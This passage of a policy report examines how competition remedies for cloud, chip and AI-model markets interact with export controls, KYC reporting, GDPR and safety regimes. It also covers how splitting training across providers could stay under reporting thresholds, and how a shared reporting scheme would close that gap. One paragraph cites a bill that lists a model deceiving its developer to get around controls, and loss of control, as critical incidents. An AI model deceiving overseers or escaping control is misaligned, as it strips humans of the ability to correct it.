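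The European Commission is also close to bringing Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds under the DMA. Neither reaches the thresholds for automatic designation, so the Commission had to investigate whether they are important gateways. On 25 June 2026 it provisionally concluded that they are, according to EUbusiness' *Microsoft, Amazon Cloud face new scrutiny under EU internet rules* (2026). CNA reported on 30 November that a final decision was due within weeks and would add new obligations to the existing ones, but the Commission had not announced it by early December. If designated, the companies would have six months to comply with interoperability requirements and limits on customer lock-in, according to The Business Times' *Microsoft, Amazon cloud arms set to face deeper scrutiny* (2026).

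In July 2025 the British cloud inquiry found that Amazon and Microsoft each held up to 40 per cent of the British market and that customers rarely switched (Mondaq, *CMA Decision To Shelve Cloud Services SMS Investigations Raises Questions*, 2026). *UK Regulator Probes Microsoft While Backing Voluntary Cloud Rules* (Kirkwood, 2026) lists the obstacles to switching, which include incompatible interfaces, staff trained on one system, and egress fees, the charges for moving data out of a cloud. The inquiry group recommended that the CMA consider giving both companies strategic market status. On 31 March 2026 the CMA's board decided not to pursue this for the time being, after both companies agreed to reduce the fees and improve interoperability. It planned to review their progress after six months (Computer Weekly, *CMA to launch strategic market status investigation into Microsoft*, 2026).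 The board did open an investigation into Microsoft's business software, which costs more to run on rival clouds, and the CMA's *Proposed decision* of October 2026 would give Microsoft strategic market status for that software.

Governments also supply computing power. The American pilot of a National AI Research Resource offers researchers time on shared machines, and the EU's "AI factories" offer it to both researchers and start-ups. Britain's Isambard-AI in Bristol has about 5,400 chips, each roughly equal to an H100, and would take about a year and a half to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. Such programmes help with smaller projects, but a frontier developer would still need the large clouds.

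The EU, the UK and the United States have not adopted the common-carriage and non-discrimination rules that competition advocates propose for dominant cloud providers, or the related proposals to separate cloud companies from model developers.

### American controls on chips and clouds

The main controls come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses sensitive exports.

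| Measure | What it does | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed KYC rule, January 2024 | American clouds verify foreign customers and report those training AI models that could help cyber attacks | No final rule appears to have followed |
| Data-centre authorisation, October 2024 | Foreign data centres that pass vetting can receive chips without separate licences | BIS withdrew it in November 2026 |
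| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Worldwide licensing of advanced chips, with tiers of countries | BIS never enforced it and rescinded it in November 2026 |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Licence needed for chips in foreign data centres that rent out a lot of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries | In force since 19 November; comments open until 19 January 2027 |
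| Remote Access Security Act | BIS gains authority over remote use of chips as well as exports | Passed the House of Representatives in January 2026 but not the Senate |

The 2024 proposal was the closest to Egan and Heim's scheme. The legal basis for its identity checks was a 2021 executive order on cyber attacks. The legal basis for its reporting duty was President Biden's October 2023 AI order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

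Export controls on chips have also been both loosened and tightened. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that officials would refuse certain chip exports to China with case-by-case review. The November rule tightened controls on renting chips. Since 2023, American rules had barred exports of advanced chips "for" a company based in China, but they did not state whether this covered renting out chips in a third country. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became leading importers of American AI chips as data centres there supplied Chinese customers.

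BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) makes exporters and data centres responsible for knowing who ultimately uses the chips. The duty applies when companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo can use more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" in one data centre or a linked group. By Nvidia's published figures, that is about 760 H100s. A data centre that already supplies such customers has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt if the exporter reports them.

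The rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had long advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, and that it had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026), but the bill lapses if the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. BIS now also contends that renting chips to Chinese companies was already illegal. A company facing a penalty for past deals could cite the agency's earlier advice in its defense.

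### One training run on three clouds

Suppose every cloud provider must report any customer that rents more than 100 units of computing power in a quarter. A developer that needs 240 units for one training run would be reported if it rented them all from one provider, but not if it rented 80 from each of three, even though all three followed the rule. With *n* separate providers and a threshold of *T*, a customer can use up to *n* × *T* units per quarter unreported. If competition policy increased the number of suitable providers from three to ten, that limit would rise from 300 units to 1,000.

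In practice, splitting a training run between distant data centres is difficult because the chips have to exchange results constantly, and connections between sites are much slower than those within one. Google trained its largest Gemini model of 2023 across several sites, but it owned all of them and the network between them. Engineers are getting better at splitting runs, so a threshold that depends on the difficulty will become less reliable whatever competition authorities do.

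Egress fees do little to prevent splitting. Copying a petabyte of training data (a million gigabytes) to another cloud at five cents a gigabyte costs $50,000, while renting 2,000 chips for a month at $2 an hour each costs about $2.9 million. A customer with a reason to avoid reporting would hardly notice the fee, but an ordinary business that stores a lot of data and computes little may find it a serious reason not to switch. Abolishing egress fees, as the Data Act will do for customers who switch, would therefore reduce security very little. Common interfaces between clouds might help a customer who splits work more, because they save engineers' time, but the connections between clouds would still be slow.

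The November rule closes part of the gap by adding up capacity across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as facilities networked to share resources and balance work as a unified whole. An operator therefore can't avoid the threshold by dividing a Chinese customer's work among its own connected sites. The rule is harder to apply when the customer uses three unrelated providers, because each would see only its own share of the work, even if that work linked their data centres closely enough to count.

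### Which measures weaken the checks

A duty to supply everyone on equal terms would directly weaken identity checks if it left providers no grounds to refuse a customer. To avoid this, the duty can require everyone to pass the same checks, including the provider's own AI team and the developers it has invested in, and let the provider refuse anyone who fails.

More suppliers do not weaken the checks as long as all suppliers have the same duties, apart from the problem of adding up their totals. Uneven rules, not a competition remedy, created the most serious gap so far, and the dominance of the American clouds did not close it. Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the Shanghai start-up INF Tech gained access to about 2,300 restricted Nvidia chips by renting servers in Indonesia. The operator bought the chips only after finding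 the Chinese customer. By Nvidia's specifications, those chips amount to nearly eight times the threshold that BIS set a year later.

Shared reporting would detect a run split between providers. Each provider could report every customer above 20 units to one authority, which would combine the figures for companies with the same ultimate owner. The authority would then receive three reports of 80 and see the total of 240. Many more customers would be reported, but most would have nothing further to do. Because providers would send the figures to the authority and not to one another, they would avoid exchanging customer details with competitors, which may break cartel law. The system would still miss providers in countries that do not take part, so Egan and Heim made international cooperation one of the four parts of their scheme.

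Officials can also vet a company once and then let it buy or rent more freely. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) did this for foreign data centres, to build "trusted ecosystems" for advanced chips. Such a system can serve competition as well as security if small operators can qualify, because a vetted newcomer gets chips on the same conditions as a large cloud. BIS withdrew the data-centre version together with the Diffusion Rule, so a foreign data centre covered by the new controls generally needs case-by-case licences. Public computing programmes also vet users, typically by requiring applicants to describe their project before they receive computing time.

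### What the checks cost rivals

Much of the cost of checking customers is the same for a small cloud provider as for a large one. A compliance programme costing $2 million a year would take a tenth of the revenue of a provider that earns $20 million, but less than 0.002 per cent of the revenue of Amazon's cloud business, which had sales of about $129 billion in 2025.

The November rule adds to this imbalance. Exporters must keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including who owns them, and treat missing information as a warning sign to resolve before shipping, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). An established cloud with a legal department can provide this information more easily than a new one.

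The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but exempts buyers whose ultimate parent company is American if the supplier files monthly reports. An American cloud company in Malaysia can expand without waiting for a licence, while a Malaysian competitor cannot. BIS's reason is the risk that chips will reach prohibited users. That risk is real, but the parent company's nationality is a crude measure of it. The separate duty covering remote access treats companies more equally because it has no exception for data centres run by American companies.

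Chip suppliers may add conditions of their own. Nvidia has told customers it will not sell to anyone who rents more than half of their chips to Chinese companies, according to Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers over China's access*. A dominant supplier that polices its customers is open to the objection from *Hilti*, but Nvidia can answer that a public authority is pursuing the same aim. Nvidia's limit is also a poor substitute for the BIS threshold, because a data centre with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,000 of them to Chinese companies and stay within the limit while far exceeding the threshold.

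Identity checks may also reveal customers' plans to cloud providers that compete with them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all build AI models, and so do some of their cloud customers. A provider can already estimate the size of a customer's training run by multiplying the number of chips by the hours used. If required to check customers' identities, it might also learn who owns the customer and what the run is for, months before a competing product appears. A small developer that fears this might split its work across several clouds to protect its plans, so officials should not treat splitting alone as suspicious.

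A cloud provider can reduce the risk that its AI business will exploit customers' answers to identity checks by keeping compliance staff separate from that business and sending sensitive details straight to the authority. Article 6(2) of the DMA also bars a gatekeeper from using non-public data that business users generate or provide on its platform to compete with them. If the Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds, AI developers that rent chips from them could rely on that ban when answering the providers' questions. The Commission has not proposed to designate Google's cloud, so its customers would have to rely on their contracts and general law.

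## Which authority decides when the aims conflict

The customer reports that cloud providers might have to file would contain security warnings, competitors' plans and sometimes personal data, and different officials have a legal duty towards each. Responsibility for Google's search records is also divided. The Commission applies the DMA and wants rivals to receive useful data, while data protection authorities apply the GDPR and want nobody to recognise the searchers. Ireland's authority supervises Google, which has its European headquarters in Dublin, and the authority in a recipient's home country supervises what the recipient does. That is Berlin's authority for Ecosia and France's CNIL for Qwant.

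Legislators wrote these laws separately and gave each authority the power to enforce its own. Specialisation has advantages, since a privacy regulator that also had to promote competition might trade one aim for the other without saying so. But a company can face two investigations of the same conduct, or one authority may order what another forbids. In *bpost* (2022), the Court of Justice accepted that two authorities may punish the same conduct under different laws if the rules are clear, the authorities coordinate and the combined penalty is proportionate. The judgment does not resolve contradictory orders.

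### Meta and the German competition authority

In February 2019 the Bundeskartellamt prohibited Facebook from requiring users in Germany, as a condition of use, to let it collect data about them from other websites and apps, and from Meta's other services such as Instagram, and link the data to their accounts. It called this an abuse of dominance, largely because it considered the data collection incompatible with the GDPR. But the Bundeskartellamt does not enforce the GDPR, and Ireland's data protection authority was the lead supervisor for Meta.

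The CJEU's *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023) allows a competition authority to find that a firm has breached the GDPR where it needs that finding to establish an abuse of dominance. The judges reasoned that access to personal data has become important to competition, so ignoring data protection law would weaken competition law. Whether a firm complies with the GDPR may be a "vital clue" to whether it competes by normal methods. The authority does not take over the privacy regulator's job, because it notes the breach only to establish the abuse.

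The judges attached a procedure to this freedom:

1. The competition authority must check whether a data protection authority or the Court has already ruled on the same or similar conduct. If so, it may not depart from that ruling, although it can draw its own conclusions under competition law.
2. It must consult the data protection authority if it doubts what an earlier decision covers, if that authority is still investigating, or if nobody has investigated and it suspects a breach.
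3. The data protection authority must answer within a reasonable time.
4. If no answer comes, or the data protection authority does not object, the competition authority may continue.

If a privacy regulator has ruled that a company's consent form is lawful, a competition authority cannot rule that the form breaches the GDPR. The competition authority can still find an abuse of dominance if the company imposes the form on rivals and exempts itself.

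The Bundeskartellamt had contacted the federal, Hamburg and Irish data protection authorities in October and November 2018. None was investigating similar facts and none objected, which the judges thought was probably sufficient. Meta later withdrew its legal challenge, and the Bundeskartellamt closed the case in October 2024 after Meta gave users more control over how it combines their data.

The procedure protects the privacy regulator's decisions better than its opinions, since a regulator that doesn't answer within a reasonable time can lose its influence on the case, and the Court did not say how long that is. The case was also easier than most conflicts over competition remedies, because the Bundeskartellamt objected to data collection that the GDPR also restricts. When an authority orders a company to share data, the remedy itself creates the privacy risk. The Court did not design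 the *Meta* procedure for that situation.

The ruling also did not directly concern the European Commission, though the article *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, in the journal European Papers, argues that the same reasoning could extend to it. That is plausible, because the judges relied on the duty of sincere cooperation, which binds EU institutions as well as national authorities. But a Commission decision under the DMA has a legal force that a German decision lacks, so it is harder to infer that the Commission must always give way.

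### The joint guidelines

The Commission and the EDPB published draft guidelines on the DMA and the GDPR on 9 October 2025. The consultation closed that December with more than 100 contributions, and the Commission promised a final text in 2026 (European Commission, *Consultation on joint guidelines on the interplay between DMA and GDPR*, 2025). The Brussels Times' *EU evaluates public feedback on merging digital markets, GDPR enforcement* gave the last quarter of 2026 as the target, but neither institution had published a final version by early December.

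The delay is not unusual. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), which concern the EU's law on online content, took a year to go from draft to final text, even though the EDPB adopted them alone. The DMA guidelines need two institutions to agree, and one of them is defending its reading of the draft in court.

On search data, the draft allows legally binding contracts and organisational rules to supplement changes to the data but not replace them. The effects of these measures must be lasting and verifiable. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Connecting Competition and Privacy* (2025), the draft emphasises coordinated enforcement, which should reduce the risk of conflicting demands. The law firm adds that coordination also makes enforcement more likely, so companies can expect more clarity but less leniency.

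The law scholar Barczentewicz, in *Comments on the interplay of the EU DMA and the GDPR*, objects that the draft leaves out Article 6(7), the duty behind the iOS and Android orders, as though it raised no serious privacy issues. The omission matters because a rival's watch may receive private messages and a rival's assistant may read the screen. He also objects that the draft treats the risks of sharing search data more strictly than those of data portability, which lets users move their own data to another service. Some difference makes sense because users request portability transfers, while search data is shared without asking the people who searched. But portability can also transfer data about other people who appear in a user's messages or photos and have not asked for the transfer.

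The Commission and the EDPB are preparing separate guidance for ordinary competition cases, where the *Meta* procedure applies. They agreed on 28 April 2026 to write it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and European Data Protection Board agreed to develop joint guidance* (2026). They scheduled an event for interested parties for 15 October, according to the EDPB's *Stakeholder event on guidelines on the interplay between data protection and competition* (2026).

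### The EDPB's comments on the Google order

The Commission sent the EDPB its draft measures for Google on 16 April 2026 and received comments 19 days later, in a letter from the EDPB's chair, Anu Talus (2026). The EDPB welcomed the deletion of identifiers and the coarser locations. It noted that the Commission had already tightened some technical measures after discussing an earlier version with it. It then asked for several changes and clarifications:

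- The text should state which data the measures cover, and the Commission should consider what would happen if Google later shared more.
- Changes to the data should play a "prominent role" in making the risk of identification insignificant.
- Contracts should deal only with the risk left after those changes.
- The Commission should evaluate the practical effect of the measures and monitor their implementation closely.

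The EDPB also raised the issue of AI chatbots, because admitting them affects both how recipients reuse the data and how they might identify people. It initially understood that recipients could train any AI model on the data. The final order bars them from using it to train general-purpose language models.

The EDPB declined to endorse the measures as a whole. It said it had commented only on certain aspects, with limited time and information, and that other aspects might affect whether the anonymisation works in practice. It called its comments "highly contextual" and warned that the same measures might not be enough elsewhere. It also said that national data protection authorities kept their powers over both Google and the recipients.

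This caution helps to explain why the EDPB seems to accept contracts here but distrust them in its general guidelines on anonymisation. Two companies can rewrite an ordinary contract, but they cannot rewrite terms that the Commission has imposed. The Commission uses the same distinction in its decision. European Law Blog reports that the Commission considered four French, Austrian and Irish decisions on identifiability and did not dispute them, but distinguished them because none involved conditions that a public authority had imposed and the parties could not change. The distinction is sound in law, but it does not protect against theft, since neither kind of contract binds a thief.

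Whether the records count as personal data also depends on the recipients' legal status. Google and each recipient are separate controllers, each deciding for itself how to use the data and answering for it under the GDPR. Mondaq's *Privacy Corner* (2026) explains that, under the EDPB's draft on anonymisation, a company that handles data on another's instructions must treat them as personal whenever the instructing company can identify people. If rivals acted on Google's instructions, the records would therefore be personal data in their hands, however well Google had altered them.

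### When Google follows the order and a national authority objects

Suppose that Google and a French search engine carry out every measure the rules require, but the CNIL tests the dataset and concludes that the search engine can still identify users. The CNIL would in effect be finding the rules inadequate. There would be little conflict if the search engine had broken the rules, because the Commission accepts that a breach can make the data personal again.

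The Commission would rely on Article 1(7) of the DMA, which forbids national authorities from taking decisions that run counter to the Commission's. It could add that access would otherwise vary by country, with a German search engine using data that a French one had to delete. Its decision also took months of technical work, which a single national authority would struggle to repeat.

The CNIL would reply that the Commission is not a data protection authority. Article 8(1) of the DMA requires gatekeepers' measures to comply with the GDPR, and Article 8(3) of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which ranks above the DMA, reserves supervision of data protection to an independent authority. In *Commission v Germany* (2010), the Court of Justice held that even a risk of political influence can compromise that independence. But European Law Blog, which raised the question of independence,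 points out that the German case was about state scrutiny of privacy regulators. The ruling does not establish that a lawful decision by another regulator infringes their independence.

Neither Article 1(7) nor Article 8(1) settles the matter. The most defensible reading is that the CNIL may investigate and publish its finding, since a factual finding does not stop anyone from complying with the order. Before blocking the data, the CNIL should send the Commission its tests and ask it to reopen the case. This would preserve one set of rules for Europe, but during the delay the recipient would keep receiving records that its own supervisor considers identifiable.

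The Commission could still take a more formal route under the GDPR. The Commission or any data protection authority may ask the EDPB for an opinion on a matter that affects several countries. If an authority then departs from the opinion, the EDPB can settle the dispute with a binding decision. Such an opinion would carry much more weight than the letter of May 2026. However, it would bind the national authorities and not the Commission, so even if it were unfavourable, the Commission's order would stand until the Commission changed it or a court annulled it.

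A national authority has more freedom when a query names someone other than the person searching. The duty to anonymise does not protect the person named, so the GDPR applies to their data in full. The Commission argues that Google may share such data because the DMA obliges it to, and that opening the search market is a public interest important enough to justify sharing health and other sensitive data. Privacy regulators and courts may test these interpretations, so a regulator worried about a query that names a patient could begin by challenging them.

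If the orders contradicted each other, Google would risk a larger fine by disobeying the Commission, because the maximum is 10 per cent of worldwide turnover under the DMA and normally 4 per cent under the GDPR. But Google does not want to share the data, and a national ban would give it a stronger excuse to refuse. The case would probably end up before the Court of Justice, because a national court cannot declare a Commission decision invalid and would have to refer the question.

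### Working arrangements

Regulators have tried several ways of settling such differences before they reach a court.

| Arrangement | Basis | What the other authority contributes | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, UK | Voluntary agreement | Joint research and common positions | Each regulator in its own field |
| CMA and ICO on Privacy Sandbox | Google's binding commitments | Advice on the privacy effects of the tools | CMA |
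| French authorities on ATT | Requests for an opinion in the case | Written answers on particular questions | Competition authority |
| DMA High-Level Group | Article 40 of the DMA | General advice | European Commission |

The CMA, the ICO and the media regulator Ofcom set up the British forum (DRCF) in 2020, and the financial regulator joined a year later. Members use it to share specialists and avoid giving companies inconsistent advice, but it takes no enforcement decisions. The Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* reports that the DRCF recently wrote to ministers about personal AI agents and what the regulators expect of companies that sell them. Such coordination is useful for new products that every member will eventually have to deal with, but when members disagree about one company, they have to fall back on their own laws. The Digital Markets, Competition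 and Consumers Act 2024 adds a firmer duty for the CMA to consult the ICO before using its digital-markets powers in a way likely to materially hamper the ICO's work.

The Privacy Sandbox commitments brought the two regulators closer together. Google had to judge its tools by their effects on privacy, competition, publishers, advertisers and users, so the CMA needed a view on privacy to assess them, which the ICO supplied. In April 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported on a draft in which the ICO found gaps that companies could exploit to identify people. But the ICO's formal role depended on the commitments, so it ended when the CMA released Google from them.

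In France, the competition authority asked the CNIL specific questions at two stages. In 2020, advertisers asked for an emergency order to stop Apple from introducing its prompt. The CNIL's opinion was broadly favourable to the prompt, and the competition authority refused the order in March 2021 but continued its investigation. The CNIL's second opinion, in May 2022, dealt with the prompt's design and found that one prompt could have replaced two.

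The French exchange produced the most useful advice of the four because the CNIL could tell the competition authority whether a milder precaution would protect users equally well. That question decided the case, and judges and competition officials find it hard to assess alone. The CNIL's answer also went against the company invoking privacy, which is some evidence that a privacy regulator does not automatically side with whoever promises more privacy. This kind of consultation works only if the competition authority is willing to ask and the privacy regulator has the staff to answer. The *Meta* ruling now requires it in many such cases.

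The DMA High-Level Group has a stronger legal basis but is less involved in individual decisions. It has at most 30 members, from the EU networks for telecoms, data protection, competition, consumer protection and audiovisual media, and must meet at least once a year. It can advise the Commission on general questions and on how the DMA interacts with other laws, but it does not vote on orders such as Google's. The EDPB's letter was more useful to the Commission in that case than a general meeting could have been.

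Confidentiality limits all these arrangements, because authorities often may not use business secrets collected for one purpose for another. German law, quoted in the *Meta* judgment, expressly lets competition and data protection authorities exchange personal data and trade secrets when their work requires it, but many authorities lack such clear permission. According to EDPB (2025) minutes, a member raised the possible need for formal legal bases for cooperation with other regulators at a June 2025 meeting. The EDPB has since called for a legal basis for sharing information, according to *DMA and GDPR*, a page by AZOP, the Croatian data protection authority.

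### Who speaks for AI safety

The independent privacy authority has a right to be consulted in some cases, but the testing bodies and supervisors for AI safety have no comparable right.

The EU's AI Office is the most powerful of these bodies because it supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act and can demand information from their developers. It is part of the Commission's digital department, which enforces the DMA jointly with the competition department, so its staff can advise colleagues who are drafting an order. But neither the DMA nor the EU's procedural regulation for competition cases gives the office a formal role, and no AI or cyber-security agency has a seat in the High-Level Group. If the AI Office warned that an order to open Android or a model was dangerous, the Commission would not have to publish or answer the warning, whereas it did in effect have to answer the EDPB.

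The AI Act creates one formal link to competition law. National authorities that monitor AI products must report each year to the Commission and national competition authorities anything they find that may matter for competition. The Act does not require a competition authority that discovers a danger while investigating a market to tell the AI supervisors. Relations with privacy regulators are further advanced. The EDPB is writing joint guidelines with the AI Office on the AI Act and data protection, according to its *109th Plenary meeting*.

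The UK AI Security Institute is part of a government department, has no regulatory powers and is not a member of the DRCF. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models largely by agreement with developers. Neither appears to have a formal role in competition cases, although an authority could ask either for help.

The two institutes could answer some questions well. If a dominant developer withheld a cyber capability from a rival, either institute could test whether an open-weight model already matched it. But both depend heavily on developers' goodwill for early access to models, and a company that lost a competition case because of an institute's evidence might be less cooperative the next time. The AI Office faces less of this risk because it can compel a developer to cooperate.

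Testing bodies can also do little to evaluate some of the safety arguments about competition. They can measure what a model does, but whether a merger or breakup would make developers race faster is a question about markets. Competition officials study rivalry but seldom consider catastrophic risks, so none of these institutions is clearly suited to assess that argument.

### American agencies in court

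The United States has no permanent equivalent of the DRCF or the DMA High-Level Group for these conflicts. The FTC covers both privacy and competition, so it does not need to consult a separate authority, but this does not guarantee consistency. Its 2019 privacy settlement with Facebook gave the company reasons to restrict developers' access, and its lawsuit the following year challenged Facebook's denial of access to rivals. Parts of one agency can conflict as easily as two agencies can, and outsiders are less likely to see the disagreement.

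Other disagreements reach the courts. In 2019 the FTC won an order that would have required the chip company Qualcomm to license its patents to competing chip makers. The Justice Department, supported by the Departments of Defense and Energy, told the appeals court that the order could harm national security by weakening an American leader in 5G technology. The court suspended the main parts of the order, noting that the government was divided. In 2020 it overturned the ruling on antitrust grounds.

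Defence officials had less success against the breakup of AT&T. In 1981 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger urged the Justice Department to drop its monopolization case because the armed forces relied on a single telephone network. The 1982 settlement broke up the company anyway, but required the separated local companies to maintain one point of contact for national security and emergencies.

Judges can therefore hear a security agency's objection in public, test it against the other side's evidence and turn it into a condition on the remedy. CAISI could give evidence in the same way if a court were considering access to an AI model. That would depend largely on the administration, because the Justice Department generally controls what federal agencies tell the courts. An administration that wanted the remedy could keep a worried agency silent, and one that wanted to protect the company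 could exaggerate a weak security concern.

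## Designs meant to serve both aims

A judge or regulator who accepts a security warning still has to write a condition that addresses it. Some such conditions are already in force, while others have only been proposed.

### Vetted access

Under vetted access, companies must qualify before they receive anything, use it only for agreed purposes, and accept audits. The EU's search-data order sets all these conditions for Google's competitors. Medical research has used vetted access for longer. The US government's database of genetic studies, dbGaP, and UK Biobank, which holds health data on half a million volunteers, both screen researchers before giving them access. In *Beyond the Binary*, the Centre for Future Generations suggests treating some powerful AI models similarly. Credentialed researchers could download the weights, and others could experiment with the model in a hosted environment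 without receiving them.

The main harm to competition is that entry requirements keep out young companies. Smaller firms could avoid part of that burden by sharing one certified environment instead of each building their own. Whoever decides which companies get access can also favour some over others. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order inviting developers to submit advanced models for government review up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners", and his administration asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners, as Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) recount in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. A company outside such a group cannot build products on a model that its competitors may already be using, so a right of appeal would help.

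Vetting works less well for weights than for data. A supplier whose shared data leaks can stop the next delivery, but one stolen copy of the weights gives away the whole capability. Honest recipients can also do damage. *Beyond the Binary* cites research showing that harmless-looking fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards without standard tests detecting it. Licence terms add little protection. Meta's licence forbade military use of its open models, but Chinese researchers allegedly used them for that purpose.

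A record of someone's illness stays sensitive for life, but stolen model weights matter less once downloadable models catch up. Suppose five vetted holders each have a 2 per cent chance per year of having their copy stolen, and the model stays ahead of downloadable ones for six months. The chance that at least one copy is stolen in that time is about 5 per cent. An authority might accept that risk for a model that speeds up routine hacking, but probably not for one that could help start a pandemic.

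Hosted access avoids most of this problem, and some holders of sensitive data now prefer it. Since 2024, UK Biobank has generally required researchers to analyse its data on its cloud platform instead of downloading it.

### Tiered openness

Tiered openness applies the screening to the model as well as to its users. Developers test a model before release, and the results determine how they may release it. *Beyond the Binary*, dated July 2025 and published as a paper in February 2026, describes roughly these levels:

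- Anyone may download the weights of most models.
- If a model exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, only verified researchers may download it, or they may use it in a hosted environment.
- If no form of release is safe enough, the developer keeps the model back. In the paper's words, "it must not be released at all".

The paper leaves it to the government institutes that test AI models to set the thresholds, and recommends that they publish their methods. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, uses safety cases, which are structured arguments that link precise claims about a system's safety to evidence. Specialists in fields such as chemical weapons would help define the threats, and security agencies could contribute classified information.

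These assessors may disagree. *Beyond the Binary* compares two 2025 reports on AI and biological weapons. The American National Academies looked mostly at specialised design tools and found no current ability to create pandemic pathogens autonomously. RAND, a research organisation, tested general language models and warned that they were rapidly approaching expert performance in biology. Both thought an attacker would still need considerable expertise, but RAND's report was much more urgent. An institute that relied on one report might put a model in a different tier from an institute that relied on the other. The institutes also have different priorities, since Singapore's concentrates on particular applications of AI and Britain's on frontier models.

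The alternative is to let developers assess themselves, which is largely what happens now. In 2025 OpenAI delayed an open-weight model to run more safety tests, but it judged the results under its own rules. Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it might help people make weapons, while DeepSeek published the weights of a model that scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks are a poor measure of danger, so DeepSeek's model was not necessarily riskier, but nobody had tested both models against a common standard.

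Even good assessors will miss some dangers. If they wrongly clear 5 per cent of dangerous models, they will more likely than not have cleared at least one after assessing fourteen dangerous models. Users also find new ways to get more out of a model after its release, so a threshold needs a margin of safety. Researchers are developing weights that resist tampering and ways to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model. Either would allow more openness if it proved reliable, but both are at an early stage.

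Competition suffers most among the most capable models, because rivals want these most and they are the most likely to fall into a closed tier. A developer that sells only closed models would gain from low thresholds for that tier, so it should not have a vote on them.

### Safety conditions on remedies

An authority can also write safety duties into the remedy. When it orders a company to sell a business, it normally has to approve the buyer. Under the European Commission's guidance on merger remedies, approval depends on whether the buyer is independent and has the money, expertise and incentive to compete. An authority could add a requirement that the buyer of an AI laboratory meet the same safety duties as the seller, and make the seller lend its testing tools and specialists until the buyer has its own. Without that help, the safety condition might leave only the largest companies able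 to buy.

Companies that receive access could have equivalent duties, and their access could be suspended if something goes wrong. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, lists events that could trigger suspension. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that three of the four events the bill would treat as critical safety incidents require no proof of harm. These are unauthorised access to weights, loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls.

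A stronger condition would pause the remedy when a model reaches a set capability threshold, for instance the ability to attack well-defended networks without help. This would let officials order access now without committing to require access to whatever the company builds in three years. No competition authority appears to have ordered such a condition.

But the pause would reward a dominant firm for crossing the threshold. If the firm released a model every four months, and each one crossed the threshold and triggered a six-month pause, rivals would always be one or two models behind, even though the authority's order remained formally in force. An independent body should therefore decide whether a model has crossed the threshold, and the firm should have to keep the withheld capability out of its own products. Each pause should end by default unless the firm shows why it should continue.

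### Permission to cooperate

Rivals could reduce some dangers by working together, but competition law limits the agreements they can make. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, but they normally treat price-fixing, market-sharing and agreements to limit output as illegal *per se*, without asking whether the agreement did any good.

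Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, reviews ways AI developers might want to collaborate. He thinks that testing one another's models, reporting incidents and developing models jointly for safety research are unlikely to cause serious trouble. An agreed pause is harder to defend because it limits output. He examines four schemes that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett described in 2023, under which developers stop work when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities.

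| Scheme | How the pause comes about | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each developer decides alone, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | Developers sign a contract to pause when any member's model fails | High, because a court could find it illegal *per se* |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer contracts with the same auditor, who tells the others when one fails | Still substantial, but with a better argument for the rule of reason |
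| Legal requirement | A law or regulator orders the pause | None |

Legal uncertainty can deter companies from cooperation that is probably lawful. A defendant that loses an antitrust case normally pays three times the damage it caused, and private plaintiffs and state attorneys-general can sue even if federal officials see no violation. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, but only on models already available to the public. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that fear of antitrust scrutiny may have been the reason for this limit, although a wish to protect trade secrets would explain it equally well.

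Such fears became more concrete in September 2026. Nine days after Amodei called for slower development, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow down, possibly harming paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026). Public statements of support are weak evidence of an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to allege more than parallel behaviour, but defending even a weak case costs money.

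Federal agencies could reduce the uncertainty by issuing guidance. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC stated that sharing technical information about cyber threats was highly unlikely to reduce competition. Their broader 2000 guidelines presumed some collaborations lawful, such as those whose members together held no more than 20 per cent of the market, but the agencies withdrew those guidelines in December 2024. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that the Justice Department is considering new guidance. Guidance may persuade courts but does not bind them, and a later administration can change it.

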